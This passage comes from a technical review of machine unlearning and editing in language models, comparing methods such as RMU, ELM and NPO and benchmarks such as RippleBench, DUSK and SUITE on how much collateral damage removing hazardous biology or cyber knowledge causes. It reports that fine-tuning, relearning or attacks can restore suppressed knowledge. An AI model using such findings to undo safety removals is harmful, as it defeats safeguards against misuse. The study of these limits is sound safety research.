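| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
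| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |

Overall MMLU scores fell by only 1 or 2 points, but virology scores fell by 16 to 35 points and computer security scores by 20 to 38. Zephyr and Yi scored no better in virology than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In every model, scores fell more in computer security than on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, though they also started higher. The overall average barely reflects these losses because MMLU covers 57 subjects. If all were weighted equally, Zephyr's 26.5-point loss in virology would lower the average by less than half a point.

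Outside these two subjects, the damage dropped off quickly. Scores on college biology fell by between 1 and 5 points. Scores on college computer science fell by up to 6 points in two models and rose by 3 in the other. That exam has only 100 questions, so these changes could easily be due to chance. Scores on WMDP's chemistry questions, which the team did not target, fell by about 3 points at most.

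Not all unlearning methods keep the damage as narrow as RMU does. Li and colleagues also tried three older methods on Zephyr, including LLMU and SSD. LLMU lowered the WMDP biology score by only 4 points, but it lowered college biology by 14 and MMLU as a whole by 13. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, lowered MMLU by 17 points and the score on the untargeted chemistry questions by 12.

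A check on the activations suggested less damage than the exam did. After RMU, Yi's activations on harmless biology and computing texts stayed close in size to those of the original model. But the check left out the knowledge most at risk, because Li and colleagues had used keywords to exclude WMDP's topics from the biology texts and had collected the computing texts by searching for terms such as "databases" and "web development".

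Removing cybersecurity knowledge may hurt defenders most, because they need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users, such as security professionals and virologists, access to the original model. This would limit the practical harm but wouldn't make the removal more precise, and it works only if the developer keeps the original weights private.

### Measuring the loss at different distances

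MMLU has too few subjects to show how damage fades as topics become less related. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built a much finer test from Wikipedia in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, names the main topic of each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. This gives 584 distinct target topics.
2. A search system turns every article in English Wikipedia into a vector that reflects its subject, and finds the 1,000 articles closest to each target.
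3. Claude picks out five to ten facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The original model and the unlearned model both answer the questions, and the researchers average the difference in accuracy at each distance from the target.

The biology test has 352,961 questions on about 70,000 topics. If $A_0(t)$ and $A_1(t)$ are the accuracies of the original and the unlearned model on topic $t$, and $d(s,t)$ is the distance from target $s$ to that topic, the damage at distance $x$ is

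$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,t)\,:\,d(s,t)=x}\big[A_0(t) - A_1(t)\big].$$

Distance can be an article's rank in the search results or the cosine similarity between the two vectors. The current version of *RippleBench* uses cosine similarity for its main results and repeats them with rank. For the target "Influenza B virus", the search ranks run roughly as follows:

| Search rank | Examples |
|---|---|
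| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| 500 and above | Lists of films, Berkeley DB |

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using already unlearned models that other researchers had released. The original model was about equally accurate at every distance from the targeted knowledge. Each unlearned model was least accurate near the targets, and with nearly all the methods accuracy recovered further away. It recovered smoothly with ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge.

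Two of the eight methods, GradDiff and TAR, did severe damage at every distance. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and TAR trains the model to withstand an attacker who tries to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Models treated with the other six methods also lost some accuracy on topics far from any target, well beyond the first 50 search results. Earlier tests of the same eight methods on MMLU had found little loss of general ability.

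The comparison does not control for how much knowledge each method removed, which may explain some of the differences. Methods that removed more knowledge near the target also tended to do more damage further away. Over eight saved stages of unlearning, accuracy fell steadily with RMU, while with ELM it dropped sharply at first and then partly recovered. Stopping ELM early could therefore do more damage than letting it finish.

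Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the shape of the curve depends on the unlearning method rather than the model. The evidence is good for ELM, which gave nearly identical curves on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. They repeated RMU on only one other model, Zephyr-7B, and tested the remaining six methods on a single model.

The RMU results on MMLU also suggest that a method's settings matter. Yi lost more than twice as many points in virology as Mixtral, after starting only 7 points higher. Li and colleagues had tuned RMU separately for each model, giving the retain term a weight of 350 for Yi, 1,200 for Zephyr and 1,600 for Mixtral. The lower the weight, the more the model lost in virology. A stronger retain term may have protected some virology knowledge, even though the retain set was general Wikipedia text. But the pattern could be a coincidence,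 since there are only three models and other settings also differed.

### What the distance scale leaves uncertain

The same search rank can mean different distances from a subject, because Wikipedia covers some subjects far more densely than others. The 400th result for influenza may still be about a closely related virus, while the 50th result for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off topic. Cosine similarity avoids this problem.

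Ambiguous words also create false neighbours. The closest results for "Agent Orange", the herbicide, include an album of the same name, a food dye called Citrus Red 2 and the article on blood oranges. Unlearning should not reduce a model's accuracy on blood oranges, so such entries make the damage near a target look smaller than it is.

Rinberg and colleagues checked the ranking by asking paid volunteers, recruited online, which of two topics was closer to a target. The volunteers agreed with the search system 85 to 97 per cent of the time when one topic was among the first ten results and the other was far down the list. When both topics were distant, their answers were no better than chance. The ranking is therefore reliable for broad bands, but not for comparing rank 300 with rank 400.

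The most serious difficulty is that the same topic can count at several distances. An article may be the 5th result for one target and the 600th for another, and its loss of accuracy enters the average at both ranks. Each question appears nearly eight times on average. Suppose that unlearning costs 20 points on every topic close to a target and nothing elsewhere. If a quarter of the articles at rank 600 are close to some other target, the curve will show a loss of 5 points at rank 600, even though accuracy has not fallen on any topic far from every target.

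This could explain part of the damage at long range, and why MMLU scores barely reflected it. Alternatively, the damage may be real but fall mostly on obscure facts, which are far more common in Wikipedia than in an academic exam. Counting each topic only at its smallest distance from any target would help to distinguish between these explanations. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option but kept the simpler average.

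The order of the answer options causes a smaller problem, because the correct answer is C for 44 per cent of the questions and A for only 10 per cent. Contrary to what Rinberg and colleagues argue, this can affect the difference between two models that answer the same questions, if unlearning damages one so badly that it keeps choosing the same letter. A model that always chose C would score 44 per cent and one that always chose A would score 10, both without using any knowledge.

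### Forgetting the questions but not the subject

The unlearned models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on *RippleBench* questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think the unlearning methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying concepts largely intact. If so, a developer who looked only at the WMDP score would think a model had lost its knowledge of a subject when it had mostly lost the ability to answer the test questions.

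The gap is real, but the evidence does not fully support this explanation. RMU's forget set contained the papers behind the WMDP questions, not the questions themselves, so the model never trained on their exact wording. The two sets of questions also differ in content. Experts wrote the WMDP questions to cover specialised, potentially dangerous knowledge, while the *RippleBench* questions cover encyclopaedia material on related topics. For example, the nearest result for "horizontal gene transfer" is "homologous recombination", which is a different process, so questions about the two are not paraphrases of each other.

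High accuracy on such questions may therefore mean that the method was precise. Asking for the same expert facts in new words would be a fairer test of whether the hazardous knowledge survived. The gap is also much larger when distance is measured by search rank than by cosine similarity.

### How much would a model lose if it had never learned the subject?

Even if removal were perfect, a model would also lose facts that depend on the removed ones. Researchers can estimate this loss by training a model on data that excludes the hazardous texts.

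In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with and without filtering. The weak filter removed only the articles a classifier labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models given filtered data spent more of their training on the remaining articles.

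The weak filter gives the clearest evidence that some loss is unavoidable. It removed biology articles from the training data but kept every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The resulting model still predicted new articles on those subjects less well than a model trained on the unfiltered data, so the absence of biology hurts related subjects even when no unlearning method has changed the weights. On more distant subjects, such as history and geography, the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one because it was trained more on them.

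The same team also trained a model with selective gradient masking, the method that Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement, and then deleted its biology subnetwork. The resulting model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its loss on medicine, chemistry and the environment fell between those of the two filtered models. On distant subjects it was slightly worse than an ordinary model, and performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 per cent less computing power.

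Masking may have caused more loss on neighbouring subjects than the weak filter because it removed biology more thoroughly. Articles labelled as medicine or chemistry also contain biology. A model trained with the weak filter learns that biology, while masking tends to direct it into the subnetwork that the researchers later delete. A filter that works on whole articles cannot separate the two kinds of knowledge when an article contains both.

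Developers can also use a filtered model to decide when to stop unlearning. Wybitul and colleagues ended each run soon after the model's loss on biology exceeded that of a model trained without the biology articles. They reasoned that any further increase would reflect damage to the model rather than removal of biology knowledge.

#### Filtering at a larger scale

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data. They listed 6,178 technical terms from the papers in WMDP's forget set, and their strong filter removed any document containing at least two of them, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. The filter also removed a good deal of harmless biology, because the list included terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory b cells". On a test set that included ordinary web pages, only 44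 per cent of the documents it flagged contained the targeted knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues found that strong filtering lowered the average score on general-knowledge tests by less than one point. They also tested harmless biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but left out virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP. Li and colleagues had counted the loss of virology, the subject that RMU damaged most, as a failure of precision. The two teams therefore disagree about whether a developer should expect a model to keep its knowledge of virology.

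The filtered models' WMDP scores suggest that much of RMU's damage to virology was avoidable. The unfiltered model answered 53 per cent of the biology questions correctly, and the model with the strong filter answered 40 per cent. Part of that score came from clues in the answer options, since always choosing the longest option gives 46 per cent. On the 868 questions left after removing those that three other language models all guessed correctly from the options alone, the filtered model scored 35 per cent, still clearly above chance. RMU left Zephyr at 26 per cent on MMLU's virology questions, which are also multiple-choice and are meant to be easier. A model that had merely never learned the hazardous material seems unlikely to do so badly, though the two models differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

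The same scores suggest that 25 per cent on WMDP, the score expected from guessing, is too low a target. A model that had never seen the hazardous material might still score above chance, so a developer who keeps unlearning until the score reaches chance may go further than necessary, and the extra unlearning can damage other knowledge.

#### Ignorance and disruption

Another of O'Brien and colleagues' tests separates a model that lacks a fact from one that can't process the subject. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the models under test each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well, because the answer was in front of them. Models that had gone through circuit breaking, one of the eight methods in *RippleBench*, often failed even then. (Circuit breaking trains a model to turn its activations on hazardous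 text in a direction unrelated to the original one.)

A developer may want this effect, since it stops the model from helping someone who supplies a dangerous paper. But the effect goes beyond removing knowledge, and a scientist who wanted a summary of a harmless paper on a similar subject could run into the same failure. General-knowledge tests do not reveal this problem, because filtering and circuit breaking had similarly small effects on those scores.

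Relearning gives further evidence that methods applied after training suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Shilov and colleagues trained several models on a mixture of biology and other articles until their loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model. This took 50 steps for the RMU model and 325 for the model with the weak filter. The experiment repeats the savings test, with a model that never learned the subject as the comparison, and shows that most of the biology was still present after RMU.

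A little harmless training might recover neighbouring knowledge if it is still present, but it can also bring back the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

#### Cybersecurity and larger models

There is much less evidence on cybersecurity than on biology. *RippleBench* has no cybersecurity version, and both filtering studies concern biology, so the main evidence is the fall in scores on MMLU's computer security test, which has 100 questions. These studies don't show how much of that fall was unavoidable.

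Most of the evidence also comes from models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The largest model in the distance measurements is Yi-34B, which was tested only with ELM. Its results closely match those of the smaller models, which is encouraging, but a much more capable model might differ. For example, it might infer more of the missing facts from the biology it kept, which would reduce the unavoidable loss in neighbouring subjects but also make the hazardous knowledge harder to remove.

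## Which locality metrics detect the damage?

RMU halved Zephyr-7B's virology score but lowered its MMLU average by only one point, so a developer who saw only the average would think the removal had been precise. Both numbers are locality metrics, which measure how well a change stayed confined to its target. Results from other locality metrics differ just as much for the same model. The metrics vary in which questions they use, how they score the answers, what they compare the scores with, and whether they report an average or the worst cases.

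### Scoring the neighbours of a single edit

Many of the editing results described earlier rely on the neighbourhood score. It comes from CounterFact, a benchmark that *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced together with ROME. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to write into a model, such as that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The neighbours are other subjects that share the true answer, French in this example, so one test prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is".

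Let $o^c$ be the correct answer to a neighbourhood prompt, $o^*$ the false answer that the edit inserted elsewhere, and $P^*$ the edited model's probabilities. The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts for which

$$P^*(o^c) > P^*(o^*).$$

This comparison uses only two answers. Suppose the model gave "French" a probability of 0.60 and "English" 0.05 before the edit, and gives them 0.10 and 0.08 afterwards, with the rest spread over nonsense. The model has almost lost the fact about Montesquieu, but the prompt still counts as a success because "French" remains more likely than "English".

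The prompts are also too easy on the edited model, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They used ROME to move the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model. If a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model then also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The ordinary test can't detect this because its prompts never mention the edited subject. Their stricter version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of every neighbourhood prompt. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the scores in per cent were:

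| Editing method | Neighbourhood score | With the edit in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 63 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

Even the unedited model lost 20 points, probably because it tends to repeat a word it has just read. The damage from an edit is therefore better measured by the gap to the unedited model on the same prompts. For ROME this gap grew from 4 points to 30, and for MEMIT from 1 to 23. Fine-tuning, with limits on how far each weight could move, went from 4 to 9, so the ranking of the methods reversed. (Fine-tuned edits also carry over less well to paraphrases, so some of this advantage may come from a weaker edit.)

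The stricter test probably detects a different kind of damage. In the ordinary test, an edit can affect Montesquieu only if his name produces a key that overlaps with Darrieux's. In the stricter test, the prompt includes Darrieux's name, which produces her key, so the edited layer returns the new value at full strength and this can influence later words. The resulting error is just as bad for the user, but the formula for key overlap doesn't predict it because it can occur even when the two keys don't overlap.

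To catch changes in all the other possible answers, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's probabilities $P$ and the edited model's:

$$\text{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}.$$

The sum covers every token $w$ in the vocabulary and is zero if nothing has changed. In the Montesquieu example, the term for "French" alone is $0.6 \times \log 6$, or about 1.1. On GPT-J, placing the edit in the prompt multiplied the divergence by 5 for ROME and by 11 for MEMIT, but only by 1.6 for fine-tuning. However, the divergence counts every change as damage, including changes that should follow from the edit.

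Some editing studies use a cruder check, called locality, of whether the model still gives the same answers to a few unrelated questions. The score can be badly misleading for a single edit. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL got a perfect locality score after the edit about the maker of Motion, even though that edit had ruined the model. After another edit, which changed the headquarters of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, its locality score was zero, although its performance on a test of physical common sense had hardly changed.

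### Perplexity as an alarm

Yang and colleagues proposed perplexity as an easier way to detect when an edit has severely damaged a model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token on a sample of text, so measuring it doesn't require test questions or grading. To test the idea, they edited three models to produce 23 versions of each, with perplexities from the original value up to about 50,000, and ran the versions on standard tasks. Versions with higher perplexity generally did worse, and the rank correlation was statistically significant for every task.

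Perplexity works well as a screening tool. The team needed only fifty sentences to check single ROME edits across CounterFact and flag every edited model whose perplexity passed 1,000. They found 77 such edits for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2-7B. The rarity of these collapses in a benchmark of nearly 22,000 edits helps explain how earlier studies missed them by testing a sample or reporting an average.

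Perplexity is much less useful for detecting damage short of collapse. When the team applied 107 ordinary edits to Llama-2-7B with MEMIT, perplexity rose from 37 to 100, which is only a tenth of the threshold for collapse. Yet the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions fell from 18.6 to 1.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity only for spotting drastic changes.

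For unlearning, the choice of text matters even more. Suppose one token in a thousand of the sample is about virology, and unlearning makes the correct token ten times less probable there. The loss on those tokens rises by 2.3, so the average loss rises by 0.0023 and perplexity by about 0.2 per cent. If the whole sample were about virology, perplexity would be ten times higher. Several unlearning studies equalise side effects by limiting the rise in loss on general Wikipedia text, but this places almost no limit on the damage to neighbouring knowledge. Measuring the loss separately on medicine and chemistry articles, as Wybitul and colleagues did, avoids this problem and takes no extra work.

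### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly what broad averages leave out. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well, that the unlearned model answers badly, and that can't be answered from the forget set. The last condition is meant to exclude knowledge that the developer wanted to remove.

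They looked for holes in two ways. The first used 200 texts from the biology forget set and the RMU-treated version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. A language model picked five keywords from each text and wrote harmless open-ended questions about them, 1,000 in total. Filtering out questions that made no sense or could be answered from the forget set left 105. Another language model then scored the answers to these "adjacent" questions from 1 to 10.

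For the second, they trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. It earned the highest reward for a valid question that produced gibberish, and extra reward for variety. The team kept the 1,627 questions that had earned the top mark for failure, filtered them as before, and removed near-duplicates until 75 were left. The results were:

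| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (share correct) | 0.585 | 0.574 |
| ARC-easy, school science (share correct) | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (share correct) | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| MT-Bench, open-ended tasks (out of 10) | 7.26 | 6.96 |
| Adjacent questions (out of 10) | 7.848 | 4.495 |
| Searched questions (out of 10) | 7.747 | 1.040 |

After RMU, 45.7 per cent of the answers to adjacent questions got the lowest possible mark, as did 98.7 per cent (74 of 75) of the answers to searched questions. The second figure is so high because the search kept only questions the unlearned model had already failed, and it would be near 100 per cent whether such failures were rare or common. It does show that the unlearned model fails a varied set of questions that the original model answered well. The figure for adjacent questions is closer to a failure rate, since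 the team wrote those without consulting the unlearned model, but it applies only to questions built around words from the forget set.

The topics of the searched questions are more informative than the scores on them. The search started from a mixture of questions near the forget set and questions based on general Wikipedia text, so it could have found failures far from biology. For RMU, it ended up with questions about viral disease, vaccines, diagnostics and similar subjects, where the overlap account predicts damage. For three methods based on gradient ascent or NPO, it also found failures in cooking, history and mythology. Those methods were used to remove answers about drugs and weapons from a different model, Mistral-7B, so the methods alone may not explain the contrast.

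Their results also show that testing on the retain set can miss damage. These three methods trained the model on TruthfulQA to preserve its abilities. Its TruthfulQA score rose, but its score on adjacent questions fell from 7.3 to between 2.3 and 3.7.

#### Has the model lost the knowledge?

A model that has only forgotten specific facts should still write fluently. When Ko and colleagues asked the RMU model how virology relates to medicine and other sciences, it produced disconnected fragments of words. On the searched questions, it averaged 1.05 out of 5 for fluency, down from 4.63. Such answers look more like suppression than lost knowledge. LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on irrelevant answers, answered a question about dental care with a remark about raw fish. Its answers to the searched questions scored 1.2 for accuracy but 2.7 for fluency.

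The scores alone don't show whether RMU suppressed knowledge or overwrote it, and the experiment didn't test whether the lost answers would come back without being retaught. Gibberish in response to virology questions is therefore weak evidence that unlearning has overwritten any knowledge of virology.

The size of the damage is also uncertain. When the team repeated LLMU with three random seeds, this time training all the weights, the average score on adjacent questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Three judge models gave similar estimates of the drop, so most of the variation probably came from the unlearning runs.

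#### Attempts to repair the holes

An obvious remedy is to teach the model the answers it has lost. Ko and colleagues tried this only on the LLMU model. They fine-tuned it on the questions they had found, either with ordinary training or by pulling its output probabilities back towards those of the original model, and then searched for new holes:

| Model | Harmful answers on the forget set | Adjacent questions | Searched questions used in repair | Newly searched questions |
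|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0% | 3.5 | – | 1.1 |
| Ordinary training | 10% | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Matching the original | 90% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 2.3 |

Both repairs restored the adjacent answers but also brought back harmful ones. Matching the original model on harmless questions brought back nearly all of the harmful material, which suggests that LLMU had mostly suppressed it rather than removed it.

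The team also added the holes to the retain set and reran the unlearning from the original model. They replaced most of the 817 TruthfulQA questions with 600 found by search and 100 adjacent ones, removed the harmful answers completely, searched again, and repeated the cycle three times. Even the 600 questions in the retain set improved only from 1.1 to 2.2 in the first round. The average mark for all adjacent questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and each new search found questions with marks close to 1.

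The low scores after each new search are weaker evidence of new damage than they seem, because the search always selects questions the model fails. Running the same search on a model fine-tuned on harmless text would show how many such failures any further training causes. The fluctuations on adjacent questions could also be variation between runs. But the poor result on the 600 retained questions doesn't depend on the search or on these fluctuations, and it shows that including questions in a retain set doesn't always protect performance on them.

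Stopping earlier would have helped more than any of the repairs. After 600 training steps, LLMU had cut harmful answers to 4 per cent, and adjacent questions still scored 7.0. By step 740 it had eliminated harmful answers, but the score had fallen to 3.4. The search could also find holes at step 600, but this is again better evidence of how the search performs than of what happens in ordinary use.

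*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar holes in models that also take images. It tested them with questions on harmless topics, such as gardening, that called for the same form of answer as the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions. RMU reduced the quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10, while scores on two of three standard benchmarks hardly changed and the third fell by a fifth. The paper's own method removes the strongest common directions from the activations before applying the forget loss. It kept quality at 7.07 on this model and eliminated harmful answers. On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it kept quality just as high, but attacks succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent before unlearning.

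### Tests built around overlap

Ko and colleagues used keywords to find neighbouring questions. Three 2026 benchmarks define closeness to the forget set more precisely, each in a different way.

#### Facts that appear on both sides

A hazardous paper usually contains textbook facts that also appear in many harmless documents. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such facts survive unlearning. Its five documents describe 120 invented professors in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 of its own. The task is to forget one document. A model trained only on the other four would still know the 60 shared professors, so an unlearned model should too.

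Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the documents and applied nine unlearning methods. They scored free answers by how much of the expected wording they contained, on a scale from 0 to 100. The general score averages six standard tests:

| Model | Only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Only in other documents | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
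| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

Across the nine methods, scores on shared facts ended 25 to 66 per cent below the retrained model's, while general ability scores ended only 1 to 12 per cent below. No method came close to forgetting the document. The exact losses partly reflect the stopping rule, because the team ended each run once the score on facts found only in other documents dropped below 70. A fairer comparison is between those facts and the shared facts, since both should have survived. Relative to retraining, scores fell further on the shared facts under eight of the nine methods and by about the same amount on both under RMU.

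The overlap account predicts this order, but the case is extreme because the forgotten document states the shared facts, so gradient ascent trains directly against them. Harmless virology that only resembles the forget set should be damaged less.

DUSK also includes a metric that uses no questions. Given one text from the retain set and one the model was never trained on, a standard test uses the model's probabilities to identify the training text. Let $A_u$ be how often the test is right for the unlearned model, and $A_r$ how often it is right for the retrained one. The retain deviation is $|A_u - A_r|/A_r$. If the test is right 95 per cent of the time for the retrained model and 70 per cent for the unlearned one, the deviation is 0.26, which means that unlearning has made the retain texts harder to distinguish from unseen ones. With NPO, the deviation rose while the model still retained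 too much of the document it was meant to forget, so damage began well before forgetting was complete.

#### Distance in a graph of facts

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) represents knowledge as a graph in which each link is a fact, such as Einstein winning the Nobel Prize. Its locality score covers facts about the same subject that are of a different type from the forgotten fact and whose answers lie more than three links from the forgotten answer. If the target is a person's place of birth, the test may include the person's profession but never nationality.

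These rules prevent anyone from inferring the forgotten fact from a retained one, but they also exclude the facts most likely to suffer collateral damage. Another of the benchmark's scores combines paraphrases, reversed questions and questions that require linking several facts, and a larger drop in this score counts as better forgetting. This is reasonable for questions that lead back to the forgotten fact, but it leaves the benchmark with no measure of damage to closely related harmless facts.

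The main result is from Mistral-7B, where a method that trains on correlated facts while forgetting the target achieved complete forgetting on direct questions and raised the locality score from 0.653 to 0.839. On Llama-3-8B, NPO raised the score from 0.728 to 0.938. Unlearning can't have taught the models that many new facts, so the score must partly reflect something else. It measures how closely an answer matches the expected wording, and fine-tuning may have taught the models to answer in that style.

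One baseline leaves the weights unchanged and only adds an instruction telling the model that it doesn't know the answer. With it, locality on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.728 to 0.273, and the model refused 72 per cent of the time. A low locality score therefore doesn't prove interference in the weights, and Dahal and colleagues are right to report refusals separately.

#### Sixteen steps away from a topic

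SUITE comes closest to separating the different ways in which a harmless question can resemble the forget set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built it around four real topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1986 Challenger disaster. For the Challenger disaster, the questions to be kept include:

- **Meaning.** Sixteen tiers run from other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, to other accidents and unrelated space missions.
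- **Form.** "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" has the same structure as a question about how long after lift-off the shuttle broke apart.
- **Wording.** One question concerns the depth of Challenger Deep, a part of the ocean floor.

There are general-knowledge questions too. To see what a coarser test would miss, Peleg and colleagues unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B using only direct questions and a simpler retain set. They then compared a test on that retain set with the full SUITE test. The percentages of correct answers for three of the methods were:

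| Questions | Original | GradDiff | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set used in training | 27.7 | 44.9 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| New questions at similar distances | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Closest tier | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Same form | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Same wording | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 |

GradDiff and NPO appear to have improved the model on the questions used in training, but both did serious damage on new questions at similar distances. RMU did little harm on those new questions but wiped out performance on the closest tier. The RMU model also reacted to every capitalised "Challenger", regardless of the question's topic, but not to the word in lower case. A list of topics ranked by meaning would not have exposed this dependence on capitalisation.

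Direct questions also made forgetting look more complete than it was. After RMU, the model could answer them for only 4 per cent of the target facts, but paraphrased, reversed or indirect questions still revealed all of the target facts.

A more detailed retain set prevented much of the damage. When the team trained on half of SUITE's questions from the closer tiers and tested on the rest, GradDiff's average over all retained questions rose from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 for the original model. RMU still did not make the model forget the target knowledge.

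Even then, the closest facts suffered most. After the team removed all four topics one after another with this better training data, the scores in per cent were:

| Method | MMLU | Closest tier | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0 | 44.0 | 42.5 | 57.2 |
| GradDiff | 57.2 | 17.3 | 37.2 | 47.0 |
| NPO | 58.2 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| JensUn++ | 57.8 | 38.7 | 40.1 | 54.6 |

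JensUn++, the team's own method, trains the model to refuse questions about the target and to match its original output elsewhere. MMLU scores changed by less than a point under every method, but GradDiff reduced the score on the closest tier by 61 per cent and NPO reduced it by 45 per cent. Beyond that tier, the damage did not decline steadily with distance. GradDiff lost a larger share on tiers 11 to 15 than on tiers 1 to 10, probably because its retain set covered only the nearer tiers. Scores for a single topic on the closest tier move in steps of 4 points, which suggests that each topic has only about 25 questions there.

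### Choosing the questions, the scale and the reference

| Metric | What it computes | Compared with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU average | Share of correct options over 57 subjects | Original model | Losses in a few subjects; garbled answers |
| Perplexity on general text | How poorly the model predicts ordinary sentences | Original model | Loss of particular facts |
| Neighbourhood score | Whether the right answer remains more probable than the edit's | Original model | Changes to all other answers |
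| Neighbourhood score with the edit in the prompt | The same comparison after a mention of the edit | Unedited model, same prompts | Facts unrelated in type to the edit |
| Adjacent questions | A judge's mark for free answers | Original model | Whether the knowledge is lost or suppressed |
| Searched questions | A judge's mark on questions chosen for failure | Original model | How common failures are |
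| DUSK shared facts | Match with the expected wording | Retrained model | Knowledge from pretraining |
| GONE locality | Match with the expected wording | Original model | The nearest facts |
| SUITE tiers and probes | Share of correct free answers by type of closeness | Original model | Overlap inside the model |

Ko and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice tests overestimate what an unlearned model can still do. Their comparison can't confirm this, because MMLU and the adjacent questions cover different subjects. MMLU's virology questions did reveal the damage from RMU, so the reassuring overall score is due more to averaging across subjects than to the multiple-choice format.

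Free-form answers can show gibberish, refusals and irrelevant replies that are not visible when a model only picks an option letter. Multiple-choice accuracy also levels off at about 25 per cent, the score from guessing among four options, so it cannot show damage beyond that point. But free-form answers are harder to score, as is clear from GONE's scores, which are higher than those of the untouched models. Asking the same questions in both formats would separate the effect of format from the effect of subject.

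**Average or worst cases.** After RMU, answers to adjacent questions got an average mark of 4.5, but few were near that mark. Of these answers, 45.7 per cent got a mark of 1, so the rest must have averaged about 7.4, close to the original model's 7.8. RMU therefore left roughly half of the answers almost untouched and ruined the other half. A developer would learn more from the share of ruined answers than from the average. Searching for the worst cases helps identify which subjects to examine next, but estimating how often a user would meet a failure requires a random sample of questions from those subjects.

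SUITE is right to judge forgetting by the worst case, counting a dangerous fact as known if any phrasing reveals it, because one successful paraphrase is enough to extract the fact. But counting a harmless fact as lost if any phrasing fails would make almost any model look damaged, because models sometimes fail on odd phrasings even before unlearning.

**Original or retrained model.** In DUSK, the measured damage is nearly the same whether the reference is the original model or the retrained one. NPO scores 25.2 points below the original on shared facts and 24.9 below the retrained model. The professors are invented and mostly unconnected, so forgetting some of them should not affect what the model knows about others. The choice of reference matters more in real biology, where some loss in related subjects is unavoidable. Only comparison with a model trained on filtered data can separate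 that loss from avoidable damage.

#### Which of them suit the interference account?

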